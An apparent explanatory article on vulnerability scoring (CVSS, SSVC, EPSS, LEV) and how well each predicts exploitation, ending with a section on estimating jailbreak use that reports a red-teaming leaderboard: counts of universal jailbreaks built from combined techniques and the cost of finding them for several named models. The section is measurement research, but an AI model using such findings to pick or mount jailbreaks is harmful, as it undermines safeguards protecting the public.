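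Designers fit such a model to past cases whose outcomes, called labels, are known. The labels for version 3 came from Fortinet, AlienVault, GreyNoise and the Shadowserver Foundation. Their sensors include honeypots (decoy machines meant to attract attacks) and systems that check network traffic for signatures, the patterns of known attacks. The data show whether any of the four organisations saw an attempt to exploit each flaw on each day. Between July 2016 and December 2022, they recorded attempts on 12,243 flaws, 6.4% of those in the catalogue.

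The other flaws may have been attacked without anyone noticing, because a sensor that relies on signatures misses any attack it has no signature for. Jonathan Spring, SSVC's lead author, wrote in a post for CERT/CC (2022) that only about 10% of catalogued flaws had a signature. Most of the sensors are also at the edge of networks that face the internet, so they are poor at detecting attacks on medical devices or factory equipment.

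The labels can also overstate the danger. Jacobs and colleagues couldn't distinguish criminals from researchers who probe the internet for vulnerable machines, though they believe the researchers account for little of the activity. F5 Labs, which joined later as a data partner, says it contributes records of internet-wide scanning and attempted exploitation.

### From a spreadsheet to boosted trees

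*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) proposed the original model, which predicted how likely a flaw was to be exploited within a year of its publication. Version 1 had 16 inputs and ran in a spreadsheet. It used logistic regression, which works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Each property of a flaw multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. If a flaw starts with odds of 1 to 99 (a probability of 1%) and published exploit code multiplies the odds by five, the new odds are 5 to 99 (a probability of 4.8%).

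Version 1 was therefore an additive score on a logarithmic scale, with weights derived from attack data. Its weakness was that each factor stayed the same for every flaw. Exploit code probably matters more for a flaw in a public web server than for one that requires physical access, but a simple logistic regression can't reflect that unless its designers add a term for the combination by hand.

Version 2, from 2022, switched to gradient-boosted trees, which find such combinations automatically. A computer builds a decision tree from past data, measures the errors in its predictions and adds another tree to reduce them. It repeats this for many rounds and combines the trees' predictions. Version 3 used 65 rounds, with trees up to 20 questions deep. Analysts can estimate which inputs affected a score most, but they can't follow the steps that led to it as they can with an SSVC tree.

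Version 2 also shortened the prediction period to 30 days. Security teams had told the designers that a one-year forecast gave them little help in deciding what to patch in the next cycle. The designers moved the calculation to a central service, which gathers new information and rescores every flaw daily.

Version 3, from 2023, had 1,477 inputs. More than two-thirds only record which company's product has the flaw. Others include the flaw's age, its CVSS labels, keywords from its description, mentions on Twitter, and whether exploit code is available on sites such as GitHub. The exploit code inputs had the most influence as a group, but the most influential single input was the number of references in the flaw's CVE entry. References can help predict attacks without causing them, perhaps because well-documented flaws are the ones that interest attackers.

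These relationships can change. Empirical Security now maintains the model, and its *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that version 3 became slightly less accurate over two years. Version 4 replaced it in 2025, with labels that also cover malware and attacks detected on individual computers. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, the current model, version 5, was released on 15 June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 flaws, with probabilities adjusted to match observed exploitation more closely.

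### Turning a probability into a decision

EPSS doesn't come with categories such as High or Critical, so its users have to choose their own threshold. CSO quotes advice from Anthropic to patch the flaws in the KEV catalogue first "and then everything above a chosen EPSS threshold". A lower threshold improves coverage (the share of exploited flaws that users select for patching) but usually reduces efficiency (the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit).

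Suppose a company has 1,000 flaws and attackers will exploit 20 of them in the next month. An exploit likelihood model gives 20 of the flaws a 30% chance of being exploited that month, 80 a 10% chance, 150 a 2% chance and the remaining 750 a 0.4% chance. Its probabilities are accurate, so attackers exploit 6, 8, 3 and 3 flaws in the four groups, respectively.

| Fix everything at or above | Flaws fixed | Exploited flaws among them | Coverage | Efficiency |
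|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 30% |
| 10% | 100 | 14 | 70% | 14% |
| 2% | 250 | 17 | 85% | 6.8% |
| 0.4% | 1,000 | 20 | 100% | 2% |

As the threshold for fixing flaws falls, each additional exploited flaw takes more work to catch. Lowering the threshold from 30% to 10% means fixing ten more flaws for each additional exploited one caught, and lowering it again to 2% means fixing 50 more.

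If a fix costs $2,000 and removes the whole danger, and an exploited flaw costs $50,000, the basic cost rule is to fix any flaw whose probability of exploitation is above 4%. The company should therefore fix the top two groups. It would spend $200,000 on fixes and lose $300,000 to the six exploited flaws it left alone, for a total of $500,000. The total would be $650,000 with a 2% threshold and $740,000 with a 30% threshold.

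For one of their comparisons, Jacobs and colleagues instead used the threshold with the highest F1 score, which averages coverage and efficiency in a way that penalises a low value of either. For version 3, this threshold was 36%. F1 is convenient for comparing models, but it ignores costs. In the invented example, it would favour the 30% threshold, the most expensive of the three.

A threshold may also need to change when the model is updated. On the same test data, a threshold of 16% gave the highest F1 score for version 2, compared with 36% for version 3. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5613* shows one flaw's score rising from 0.09% to 0.69% on the day version 5 was due. The new version probably caused the increase, but a team watching for sudden rises could have mistaken it for a sign of an attack.

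Teams can also use a probability inside a decision tree. CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* suggests using EPSS as additional evidence when answering SSVC's question about exploitation. A low-probability flaw that could kill people can still get a short deadline, because impact is a separate question in the tree.

### Good rankings and good probabilities

A team that can fix 100 flaws a month could work down the list ranked by the exploit likelihood model until it runs out of time. This requires the model to have good discrimination, meaning that it ranks flaws that get exploited above the others. To compare a flaw's probability of exploitation with the cost of a fix, the team also needs the model to be calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the flaws given a 10% probability is exploited.

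A model can be well calibrated without ranking flaws well, and vice versa. Suppose one model gives all 1,000 flaws a 2% probability of being exploited. It is perfectly calibrated, because attackers exploit 20 of them, but it doesn't help anyone choose which flaws to fix. A second model gives the 20 exploited flaws 60% and the other 980 flaws 40%. It ranks them perfectly, but its probabilities add up to 404 exploited flaws instead of 20. With the 4% threshold, a company would fix no flaws if it used the first model and all 1,000 if it used the second.

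A reliability diagram shows how well a model is calibrated. An analyst groups flaws with similar predicted probabilities, then plots each group's average probability on the horizontal axis and the share that attackers exploited on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model has every point on the diagonal. The constant model has a single point, on the diagonal at 2%. The perfect ranking has one point far above the diagonal (60% predicted, 100% observed) and one far below it (40% predicted, 0% observed).

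Jacobs and colleagues' diagram for version 3 follows the diagonal closely. However, most flaws have probabilities near zero, where the difference between 0.1% and 0.5% is almost invisible on a scale that runs to 100%. Across 200,000 flaws, that difference amounts to 800 exploited flaws.

The Brier score summarises a model's errors in one number:

*Brier score* = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if attackers exploited the flaw and 0 if they didn't. A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. If a model gives a flaw a 30% chance of being exploited, the flaw adds 0.49 to the sum if attackers exploit it and 0.09 if they don't.

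| Model for the 1,000 flaws | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every flaw | Perfect | None | 0.0196 |
| 60% for exploited flaws, 40% for the others | Very poor | Perfect | 0.1600 |
| The four groups from 0.4% to 30% | Perfect | Fairly good | 0.0173 |

The score reflects both qualities, so a poor score doesn't show which one is lacking. It also has to be compared with a baseline, because when exploitation is rare, even a useless model scores close to zero. Here, the four-group model is useful but scores only slightly better than the constant one.

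Jacobs and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.0162 for EPSS version 3 and call it "objectively very low". Sensors recorded exploit attempts on about 4% of catalogued flaws in the test month, so a model that gave every flaw a 4% probability would have scored about 0.04. EPSS scored about 60% lower than that, which is better evidence of its value than the low score alone.

Individual cases prove little about calibration. Empirical Security's *Probability and Prediction* argues that people who say EPSS "failed to predict" an attack misunderstand probability. If attackers exploit a flaw that had a 3% score, the score may still have been right, because about three in every 100 such flaws are expected to be exploited. Showing that the score was wrong would take a large number of similar cases.

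### Estimating whether attackers have already struck

EPSS predicts exploitation over the next 30 days, but a team may also want to know whether attackers have already used a flaw. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), a NIST paper, proposes a metric called LEV to estimate this from the flaw's past EPSS scores.

They divide the flaw's history into 30-day windows and take the EPSS score from the first day of each. If the score for a window is *p*, the chance of no recorded exploitation in that window is 1 − *p*. For two windows, the rules of probability give

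P(none in either) = P(none in window 1) × P(none in window 2, given none in window 1)

Further windows add further factors of the same kind. If each EPSS score is the probability of exploitation for a flaw with no earlier attacks, the chance of no exploitation in any of *n* windows is the product of all the values of 1 − *p*. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one:

LEV = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *pₙ*)

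If the last window is incomplete, LEV reduces its score in proportion to the days elapsed. Suppose a flaw scored 10% in its first window, 20% in its second and 10% in its third, but only 15 of the third window's 30 days have passed. The last score counts as 5%, so LEV is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.316, or about 32%.

Small probabilities can add up over time. Mell and Spring give the example of a WordPress plugin flaw that scored no higher than 16% in any of its 20 windows but had an LEV of 70%.

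The LEV calculation assumes that the windows are independent, or that each score gives the probability of exploitation for a flaw nobody has exploited before. Both assumptions may be false. Suppose 100 similar flaws each score 5% in every window, and attackers exploit the same five flaws every time. The scores are perfectly calibrated, because attackers exploit 5% of the flaws in each window. But after 20 windows, LEV is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% for every flaw, which implies 64 exploited flaws when there are only five.

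Mell and Spring call LEV a lower bound, arguing that attackers tend to keep using a flaw that has worked, so EPSS scores are too low for flaws with past attacks. But LEV needs the probability of a first attack, and the example shows that persistent attacks on a few flaws can make a shared score too high for the rest. Mell and Spring do acknowledge that LEV's assumption of independence may be mistaken, and that its margin of error is unknown because the exploitation data needed to test it aren't public.

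The problem is related to the EPSS designers' decision not to use the sensors' records of recent attacks as an input. They tried including the records, according to the FIRST explanation that Mell and Spring reproduce, but the model relied on them so heavily that any flaw without a recorded attack got a low score, even if it was likely to be attacked later. Version 3 does use a flaw's presence in the KEV catalogue as an input. Because EPSS leaves out the attack records, FIRST advises that evidence of active exploitation should override the EPSS score.

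Mell and Spring suggest giving every flaw in KEV a value of 1 and every other flaw the higher of its EPSS and LEV values. This may be useful for ordering a queue, but the result mixes the chances of past and future exploitation. That makes it unsuitable as the probability in the cost rule, which concerns harm during the delay.

### What the probability leaves out

EPSS doesn't estimate the damage an attack would do. Fluid Attacks' *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* gives the example of a flaw that lets code escape from vm2, a tool meant to isolate it. The flaw has a CVSS score of 10.0, but its EPSS score on 3 November 2026 was 1.04%. A company that runs strangers' code next to its customers' data might still fix this flaw first because of the damage an escape could do.

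*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that the score doesn't account for a user's own defences. It is the probability of an attempt anywhere in the data partners' networks. Jacobs and colleagues suggest combining scores to find the chance that attackers will exploit at least one of the flaws on a particular machine. For a server with 50 independent flaws that score 2% each, the formula gives 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. But this is the chance that a sensor somewhere will record an attempt on at least one of those flaws, and it would be the same if the server were switched off.

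An organisation unlike those in the training data may also get misleading scores. Spring recommends that organisations check how often EPSS leads them to prioritise unimportant flaws and how often it leads them to overlook important ones. Outsiders can't easily investigate why such errors occur, because FIRST doesn't publish the underlying data or the model's code.

EPSS can't score a flaw without a CVE number. Spring notes that this makes it unsuitable for many software suppliers and bounty programmes, which often have to rank flaws before they are published. EPSS also can't score misconfigurations, which never get a number. Version 1 could score an unpublished flaw because anyone could enter its properties in the spreadsheet, but the designers gave up that ability when they moved to a central service. Jailbreaks don't normally have CVE numbers, so an AI developer that wants similar estimates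 would need its own model and records of attacks.

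## Do the scores pick out the flaws that are really exploited?

To test a scoring system, researchers compare flaws' scores on a given date with a record of attacks. The baseline is random selection. A team that picks 15% of its flaws at random will catch about 15% of those that attackers exploit. Its efficiency (the share of its picks that attackers exploit) will equal the share of all flaws that attackers exploit, known as the base rate. CVSS does somewhat better than chance. EPSS does much better, although most of the evidence comes from its own designers. Researchers have hardly tested SSVC in this way.

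### CVSS against a record of attacks

*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013) checked 49,599 flaws from the main US database against the security company Symantec's records of attacks. Those records listed 1,277 exploited flaws, a base rate of about 2.6%.

Simply comparing scores could mislead, because flaws in Symantec's records may differ from the rest for other reasons. For example, Symantec might never record attacks on software that its customers don't use. The two researchers therefore borrowed the case-control method, which doctors used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer by comparing patients with similar people who didn't have the disease. They drew random samples of flaws that do similar kinds of damage to the exploited ones, and repeated the draw 400 times. The later journal version is *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits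 using case-control studies* (2014).

In a typical sample, attackers had exploited 48 of the 960 flaws with medium or high scores (5%) and 4 of the 289 with low scores (1.4%), with a score of 6 as the dividing line. The difference of about 3.5 percentage points was too large to attribute to chance.

In this research, fixing flaws by CVSS score worked slightly better than picking them at random, though people often summarise it as showing no improvement. The flaws with medium or high scores included 92% of the exploited ones, but they also made up 77% of the sample, so a random selection of the same size would have caught 77%. Efficiency, the share of selected flaws that were exploited, rose only from 4.2% to 5%. Flaws with low scores were less likely to be exploited, but there were too few of them for skipping them to save much work.

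The choice of cutoff score also matters. In the researchers' raw counts, attackers had exploited roughly 9% of the flaws that scored 9 or more, 2% of those between 6 and 9, and 1% of those below 6. A team that fixed only the top group would have been over three times as efficient as one choosing flaws at random, but it would have missed 52% of the exploited flaws. These counts don't correct for differences in what Symantec could see.

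The exploitability half of the score was part of the trouble because it hardly varied. Almost every flaw got between 8 and 10 on it, whether or not anyone had attacked it. Attackers seemed to weigh effort against reward in a way the score didn't capture. Flaws of medium difficulty and high impact made up 33% of the exploited flaws but only 8% of the database. These scores came from version 2 of CVSS, and FIRST has since changed the metrics.

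Criminals sell kits of ready-made attacks, and a flaw's presence in a kit was a better sign of exploitation than its score. About 76% of the flaws in those kits also appeared in Symantec's records of attacks, compared with 4% of flaws that had public exploit code but weren't in a kit, and 2% of the rest. But a flaw in a kit is already close to being exploited, so this is nearer to detection than to prediction. The kits also covered less than 7% of the flaws that Symantec had seen in attacks.

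Symantec's records come from products that protect ordinary users, so they tend to miss attacks aimed at one organisation. They also show only whether attackers used a flaw, not how often. FIRST, which makes CVSS, says that it measures severity and shouldn't be used to measure risk, so comparing CVSS scores with attacks tests a use that FIRST advises against. That use is still common. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* and found that 59% used CVSS to decide which flaws to fix first.

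### How much better EPSS does

Jacobs and colleagues trained version 3 of EPSS on data up to the end of October 2022 and used it to score every published flaw on 1 December. Over the next 30 days, their partners' sensors detected attacks on almost 8,000 of these flaws, about 4%. The table compares several rules on that month's data. For EPSS and CVSS, it uses the threshold with the best F1 score.

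| Rule | Share of all flaws selected | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPSS version 3, 36% or more | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| EPSS version 2, 16% or more | 4.0% | 44.8% | 45.5% |
| EPSS version 1, 20% or more | 2.9% | 31.1% | 43.0% |
| CVSS, 9.7 or more | 13.7% | 32.3% | 6.5% |
| In the KEV catalogue | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |
| In Metasploit, a public attack toolkit | 1.0% | 14.9% | 60.5% |

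A system can look better or worse depending on the threshold chosen, so researchers also plot efficiency (precision) against coverage (recall) for every possible threshold. The area under this precision-recall curve is 1 for a perfect ranking and about equal to the base rate for a random one. EPSS scored 0.30 in version 1, 0.43 in version 2 and 0.78 in version 3. CVSS scored 0.05, compared with about 0.04 for a random order.

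The area under the ROC curve, a more familiar measure, gives a more favorable picture. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) reports an area of 0.838 for the first EPSS model, which means that an exploited flaw ranked above an unexploited one about 84% of the time. But if a company has 1,000 flaws and attackers will exploit 20 of them, a typical exploited flaw could rank above 84% of the 980 unexploited flaws and still have 157 of them ahead of it. When exploitation is rare, the precision-recall curve is a better guide to how much work a team will waste.

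EPSS can cover the same share of exploited flaws as CVSS with far fewer fixes. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have covered 82% of the exploited flaws, but required fixing 58% of all published flaws. Using EPSS, the same coverage required fixing only 7.3%. Jacobs and colleagues also compared the two systems when only 15% of all flaws could be fixed, which is about the share of its open flaws that a typical company fixes in a month. Within that limit, choosing flaws by EPSS covered 90.4% of the exploited flaws, while choosing them by CVSS covered 33.5%.

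The CVSS figures don't quite agree. The reported efficiency of 6.1% in this last comparison would mean about 1,700 exploited flaws out of 28,000, but a third of almost 8,000 would be about 2,600. The CVSS results may cover only the flaws that had a version 3 score. Both counts are far below the roughly 7,000 that EPSS picked out.

Subtracting these results from each other shows what a team gets as it works down the EPSS list.

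| Position in the EPSS ranking | Number of flaws | Exploited within 30 days | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 36% or more | 6,700 | 5,300 | 79% |
| From 8.8% to 36% | 7,300 | 1,100 | 15% |
| The rest of the top 15% | 14,800 | 650 | 4% |
| Everything else | 163,000 | 750 | 0.5% |

A low score doesn't mean a flaw is safe. Each flaw in the last row was very unlikely to come under attack, but together those flaws made up about a tenth of the exploited ones.

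The table also gives a rough check on calibration. Flaws with scores between 8.8% and 36% should have an exploitation rate within that range, and 15% were exploited. There is little other evidence except the designers' own reliability diagram and Brier score for the same month. Outsiders seem not to have published any test of EPSS's calibration, and two newer versions have since replaced the one the designers tested. A company that compares the probabilities with the cost of a fix should therefore check them against its own records or a public list of attacks.

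Another weakness is that the same four organisations supplied the attack data used to train and test the model. Companies may write detection signatures sooner for flaws that have public exploit code. The model would then learn partly which flaws attackers use and partly which ones the sensors detect, and both would raise its test score. Suppose attackers exploit 100 flaws with public code and 100 without, and the sensors detect 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. A rule that selected all the flaws with public code and no others would appear to have 80% coverage, but its real coverage would be 50%. *FORGE* (2026) describes a related problem with EPSS, which relies heavily on whether exploit code exists even though nobody checks whether the code works.

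*Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* cites a study in which an EPSS threshold of 8.8% caught only 49% of the positive cases, compared with the 82% that Jacobs and colleagues found. Studies count different flaws and attacks, which could explain much of the gap, but a company shouldn't assume it will catch 82%.

### Four systems on the same flaws

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* applies CVSS, EPSS, CISA's version of SSVC, and a score called the Exploitability Index to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The Exploitability Index comes from a neural network that reads descriptions of flaws, and isn't Microsoft's index of the same name. EPSS covered only 458 of the flaws on the day the researchers collected its scores.

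The four systems prioritized different flaws, and only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four. Ties also made the lists hard to use, with 178 flaws having the same CVSS score as the one in 20th place. A team working through the top three occupied levels of each scale would have four flaws to fix under EPSS and more than half of the 600 under CVSS.

The researchers also report almost no agreement beyond chance between any two systems, but this statistic exaggerates the conflict. They cut the CVSS and EPSS scales into ten equal bins and counted the systems as agreeing when a flaw fell into the same bin on both. EPSS puts most flaws below 10%, because most are unlikely to be attacked in a given month, while CVSS puts most of Microsoft's flaws in its upper half. The two systems could therefore rank every flaw in the same order and still almost never put one in the same bin. The correlation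 between their rankings is a fairer comparison, and it was weak to moderate. Since CVSS measures severity and EPSS measures likelihood, even perfect versions of both would often disagree.

Only 13 of the 600 flaws were in KEV, which limits how well the sample can show whether CVSS or EPSS better picked out the exploited flaws. CVSS gave 12 of the 13 a score of 7 or more, but this is weak evidence in its favor because over half of all the flaws scored that high. With only 13 cases, the true share of exploited flaws that score 7 or more could also be anywhere from about 64% to almost 100%. EPSS gave nine of the 13 less than 10%, gave one more than 70%, and had no score for the other three.

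The SSVC results don't test whether SSVC can predict exploitation, because the analysts answered the exploitation question with "active" whenever a flaw was in KEV, and the researchers then checked how SSVC had ranked the flaws in KEV. The results do show how much the rankings depend on the impact question. With high impact, all 13 exploited flaws got Act, the most urgent outcome. With low impact, none did, and five got Track, the least urgent.

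The study's larger test covered all 1,226 flaws then in KEV. The researchers looked up each flaw's EPSS score at the start of every month before CISA listed it. Only 19.9% of the flaws had ever reached a score of 50% before they were listed, and 22.4% had no score before then. The researchers conclude that EPSS "rarely predicted exploitability".

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. A company whose fixes cost far less than an attack would use a much lower threshold than 50%. The researchers don't report how many of the flaws passed 4% or 10%, or how many flaws outside KEV passed 50%, so nobody can calculate any threshold's efficiency from their results. Monthly snapshots also miss a score that jumps mid-month. And the test mostly covers older EPSS models. KEV already had 866 flaws when Jacobs and colleagues collected their data at the end of 2022, so about 70% of the listings came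 before version 3 of EPSS was in use.

The missing scores are harder to dismiss, because attackers who discover a flaw first may exploit it before it has a CVE number, and no version of EPSS can warn about it then. *FORGE* cites a similar finding by Parla that EPSS scores are often low or missing when severe flaws enter KEV. A team that relies on EPSS alone will respond to these flaws late.

### Do two people give the same flaw the same rating?

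A score can't predict attacks well if it depends on who assigns it. Wunder and colleagues asked 196 participants to rate four flaws each using CVSS version 3.1. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that an attacker triggers with a malicious PDF, about 60% called the attack local, because the victim opens a file on their own machine, and 40% called it a network attack, because the file arrives over the internet. On the scope metric, participants split roughly 60 to 40 for all five flaws the researchers examined, and one participant compared asking people about scope to tossing coins.

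A disagreement about one label can move a score by a whole point. If a malicious PDF gives the attacker complete control, the base score is 8.8 if the scorer labels the attack "network" and 7.8 if the scorer labels it "local". When different people score two flaws, a one-point gap may therefore reflect only a difference in labelling.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Each participant rated four flaws, so if changes were independent, about a quarter of the ratings would have to change to produce that figure. That is still a lot for a five-level scale when the flaws themselves hadn't changed.

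People who had used CVSS for years were no more accurate than newer users. Those who consulted the official documents while scoring were more accurate, but about 30% of participants had never read them. Some participants worked backwards from the score they wanted. One picked "physical" as the attack vector to force a low score for a problem that didn't seem serious. In such cases the score only reflects the analyst's first impression.

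The researchers had deliberately chosen metrics that experts find hard to agree on, so the average flaw probably causes less disagreement. But the flaws were of common types, and earlier studies also found disagreement. Wunder and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which 38% of 384 participants' ratings differed in severity from those in the US database. Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments*, used 30 of the flaws that FIRST had used to develop CVSS. Computer science students were less accurate than security students and professionals, but the more accurate groups' scores also varied widely. These results are compatible with the finding that the CVSS equation reproduces expert opinion to within half a point, because the experts in that test received descriptions with the labels already filled in, and people disagree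 about which labels to choose.

Decision trees have the same problem, though there is much less evidence about it. In the SSVC pilot study, Spring and colleagues had six of the method's authors assess nine flaws and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance.

Analysts' agreement was high on whether anyone was exploiting the flaw (0.81) and fairly high on technical impact (0.68). It was moderate on exposure (0.48) and close to zero on the impact on the organisation's mission (0.15) and on safety (0.12). If all possible answers were equally common, these figures would mean that two analysts agreed about 87% of the time on exploitation and 29% on safety.

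For the final result, kappa was 0.23 for suppliers and 0.30 for deployers. These figures probably understate agreement, because the researchers compared whole paths through the tree, so two analysts who gave different answers but reached the same priority counted as disagreeing. Other features of the study made agreement easier. Everyone worked from the same fact sheet, so differences in where they searched couldn't cause disagreement, and the analysts met to discuss their differences before the researchers calculated kappa. Spring and colleagues then rewrote several definitions and replaced one question, but didn't repeat the test.

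In the pilot, people agreed on questions they could settle by looking something up and disagreed on questions about consequences. CISA's 2026 directive leaves out the questions about mission and safety, so its answers should be more consistent, but it gives a flaw in a hospital's insulin pumps the same deadline as one in a booking system. Language models don't yet answer SSVC's questions reliably either. *FORGE* cites an evaluation in which they consistently overrated flaws and agreed poorly with experts.

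### Missed attacks and late labels

All these results depend on incomplete records of attacks. In December 2022 the EPSS sensors detected attacks on only 53% of the flaws in KEV. Attackers had used all of these flaws at some point, so either they had stopped using the other 47% or the sensors missed the attacks. If sensors miss attacks at random, efficiency looks lower than it is, because some fixes counted as wasted stopped real attacks. If they miss particular kinds of attack, such as those on factory equipment or a single target, a model can look accurate but be useless to the organisations that face those attacks.

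*Ties at the Top* (2026), a comparison of CVSS and EPSS, points out that the date on which CISA adds a flaw to KEV isn't the date on which attacks began. Suppose attacks start on 1 March, researchers publish exploit code on 10 March, the EPSS score rises on 11 March and CISA lists the flaw on 20 March. Measured against the listing date, EPSS would appear to give nine days' warning, although its score rose ten days after the first attack. *Ties at the Top* leaves out flaws that were already in KEV on the day of the decision. This prevents the most obvious kind of hindsight, but EPSS could still get credit for predicting attacks that had begun before CISA listed the flaw.

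### When attackers, defenders and flaws change

Acting on a forecast can make it look wrong. If every company quickly patches the flaws with high EPSS scores, attackers have fewer machines to attack and may lose interest. This effect is weaker for EPSS than it might be, because its sensors count failed attempts too, and automated attacks often continue long after most machines are patched.

Attackers can also read the scores. Jacobs and colleagues mention that attackers might switch to low-scoring flaws, knowing that defenders will leave those for later, or post misleading material on sites that EPSS uses as inputs. The researchers had no evidence that anyone was doing either. A study of past data would reveal the problem only after attackers had changed their habits.

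More than 100,000 new software vulnerabilities were publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to the technology site Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

The share of flaws that are exploited has held steady while the total has doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has also doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. A team that can fix only as many flaws as last year will fall behind, even if its scoring system is just as accurate. The steady overall share also doesn't prove that the same features still identify the dangerous flaws. A scoring model trained on flaws that people found may do worse on those that AI finds, and studies with data from 2022 or 2024 can't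 show whether it does.

The base rate also affects efficiency directly. A rule that selects 80% of exploited flaws and 5% of the others has an efficiency of 40% if attackers exploit 4% of all flaws, but about 19% if they exploit 1.4%, even though it selects the same share of each group. Comparing efficiency across studies is therefore risky. VulnCheck's 1.4%, Symantec's 2.6% and the 4% that the EPSS sensors recorded in one month come from different definitions of exploitation, different sets of flaws and different periods, so they don't show that attacks have become rarer.

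### What this supports for each kind of rule

Severity scores are poor predictors of which flaws attackers will use next. They may still be reasonable for comparing damage, but none of these studies measured damage, so there is no direct evidence that a flaw rated 9 does more harm when exploited than one rated 6. A team that uses CVSS should treat differences of a point or less as ties, have people score with the documentation open, and use another source for information about attacks.

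The evidence on decision trees supports individual questions more than whole trees. Whether a flaw is in KEV is easy to check and informative about current danger, but acting only on KEV flaws would have missed 94% of those that sensors detected under attack in December 2022. A tree therefore needs other grounds for setting a short deadline, as CISA's has. Nobody has shown that organisations using SSVC suffer fewer successful attacks for the same amount of work than those using another method. That comparison would be the right test for a method that recommends actions, but it would need data from many organisations over several years.

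Exploit likelihood models have the best record, within limits. For widespread attacks on published flaws, EPSS can save a team most of the work that a CVSS threshold would require. The evidence is much weaker for targeted attacks, and EPSS doesn't help with flaws that attackers find before defenders do. Its advantage also depends on millions of recorded attacks and daily updates to its scores, so we can't assume that a likelihood model without such data would do as well.

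## Can anyone estimate how likely a jailbreak is to be used?

AI developers have no equivalent of EPSS. Researchers can measure how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak, how often attempts succeed and how much misuse appears in real traffic. To turn these measurements into a probability of use, a developer would also have to know how many attackers there are, what they want and which other models they could use, and good data on this is scarce.

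### What EPSS has and AI developers lack

EPSS relies on a shared catalogue of flaws, shared records of attacks, thousands of past cases, and flaws that stay the same long enough for old records to be useful.

The CVE list gives each software flaw a number, so different companies can tell when they are seeing attacks on the same one. Jailbreak reports go to many separate places. Anthropic takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, for example, while OpenAI runs its own bounty programmes. Developers could create a common catalogue, but they would have to agree on what counts as one jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) collects 67 building blocks for jailbreaks and calculates that attackers could combine them in more than 100 million ways. It would be impractical to list every combination, and a list of only the building blocks wouldn't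 show which combinations work.

Developers could also share more records of attacks. EPSS gets its data from decoy machines and network sensors, but usually only the developer, its cloud partners and the customer can see what people ask a hosted model. Developers could publish weekly counts of the accounts that used each catalogued technique, without revealing any conversations. This wouldn't help with open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines.

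Past cases are lacking partly because too little time has passed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". Such cases help other developers recognise attackers' methods, but they can't show what share of jailbreaks attackers use, because that also requires a count of the jailbreaks nobody used. A developer could start counting both used and unused jailbreaks by searching its logs for each one 30 days after it was reported. It would need many reports, because if 100 jailbreaks each had a 10% chance of being used, the number used could easily be anywhere from 4 to 16, and it would be hard to tell whether 10% was a better estimate than 6% or 15%.

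Flaws in AI models are unstable because retraining a model or its classifiers can change how well every jailbreak works. In ordinary software, a flaw stays the same until someone installs a patch, which usually leaves other flaws as they were. Timm and colleagues tested the same expert-assembled set of jailbreaks on two versions of xAI's Grok. In biology, ten of them worked across most requests on Grok 4.3 and none did on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the number stayed about the same or rose. Anyone relying on records of attacks on the old version would have overestimated the danger in biology and possibly underestimated it in other domains.

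### What it costs to find a jailbreak

More people can afford a cheap jailbreak than an expensive one, so cost is a rough proxy for how likely a jailbreak is to be used. FAR.AI, the nonprofit where Timm and colleagues work, launched a public leaderboard based on this idea in July 2026. They tested four models on 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They tried 1,000 random combinations of their building blocks and 500 that an experienced red-teamer chose.

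The researchers first tested each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tested it on 24 more, and if it again worked on at least half, they tested it on the full set of 72. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain. They used three automated checks to determine whether an answer counted as a success.

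| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the expert's 500 | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,200 |

The average cost is the total spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker who needs only one would pay. That depends on the price of each attempt, the number of combinations tried before one works, and the number of attempts needed to confirm that it works reliably. They gave near-duplicates less weight, because ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten different tricks. In the domains where they found universal jailbreaks, an attacker who first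 screens combinations cheaply would pay $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. Without the screening, the cost was roughly five to eleven times higher. The models ranked the same either way, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts.

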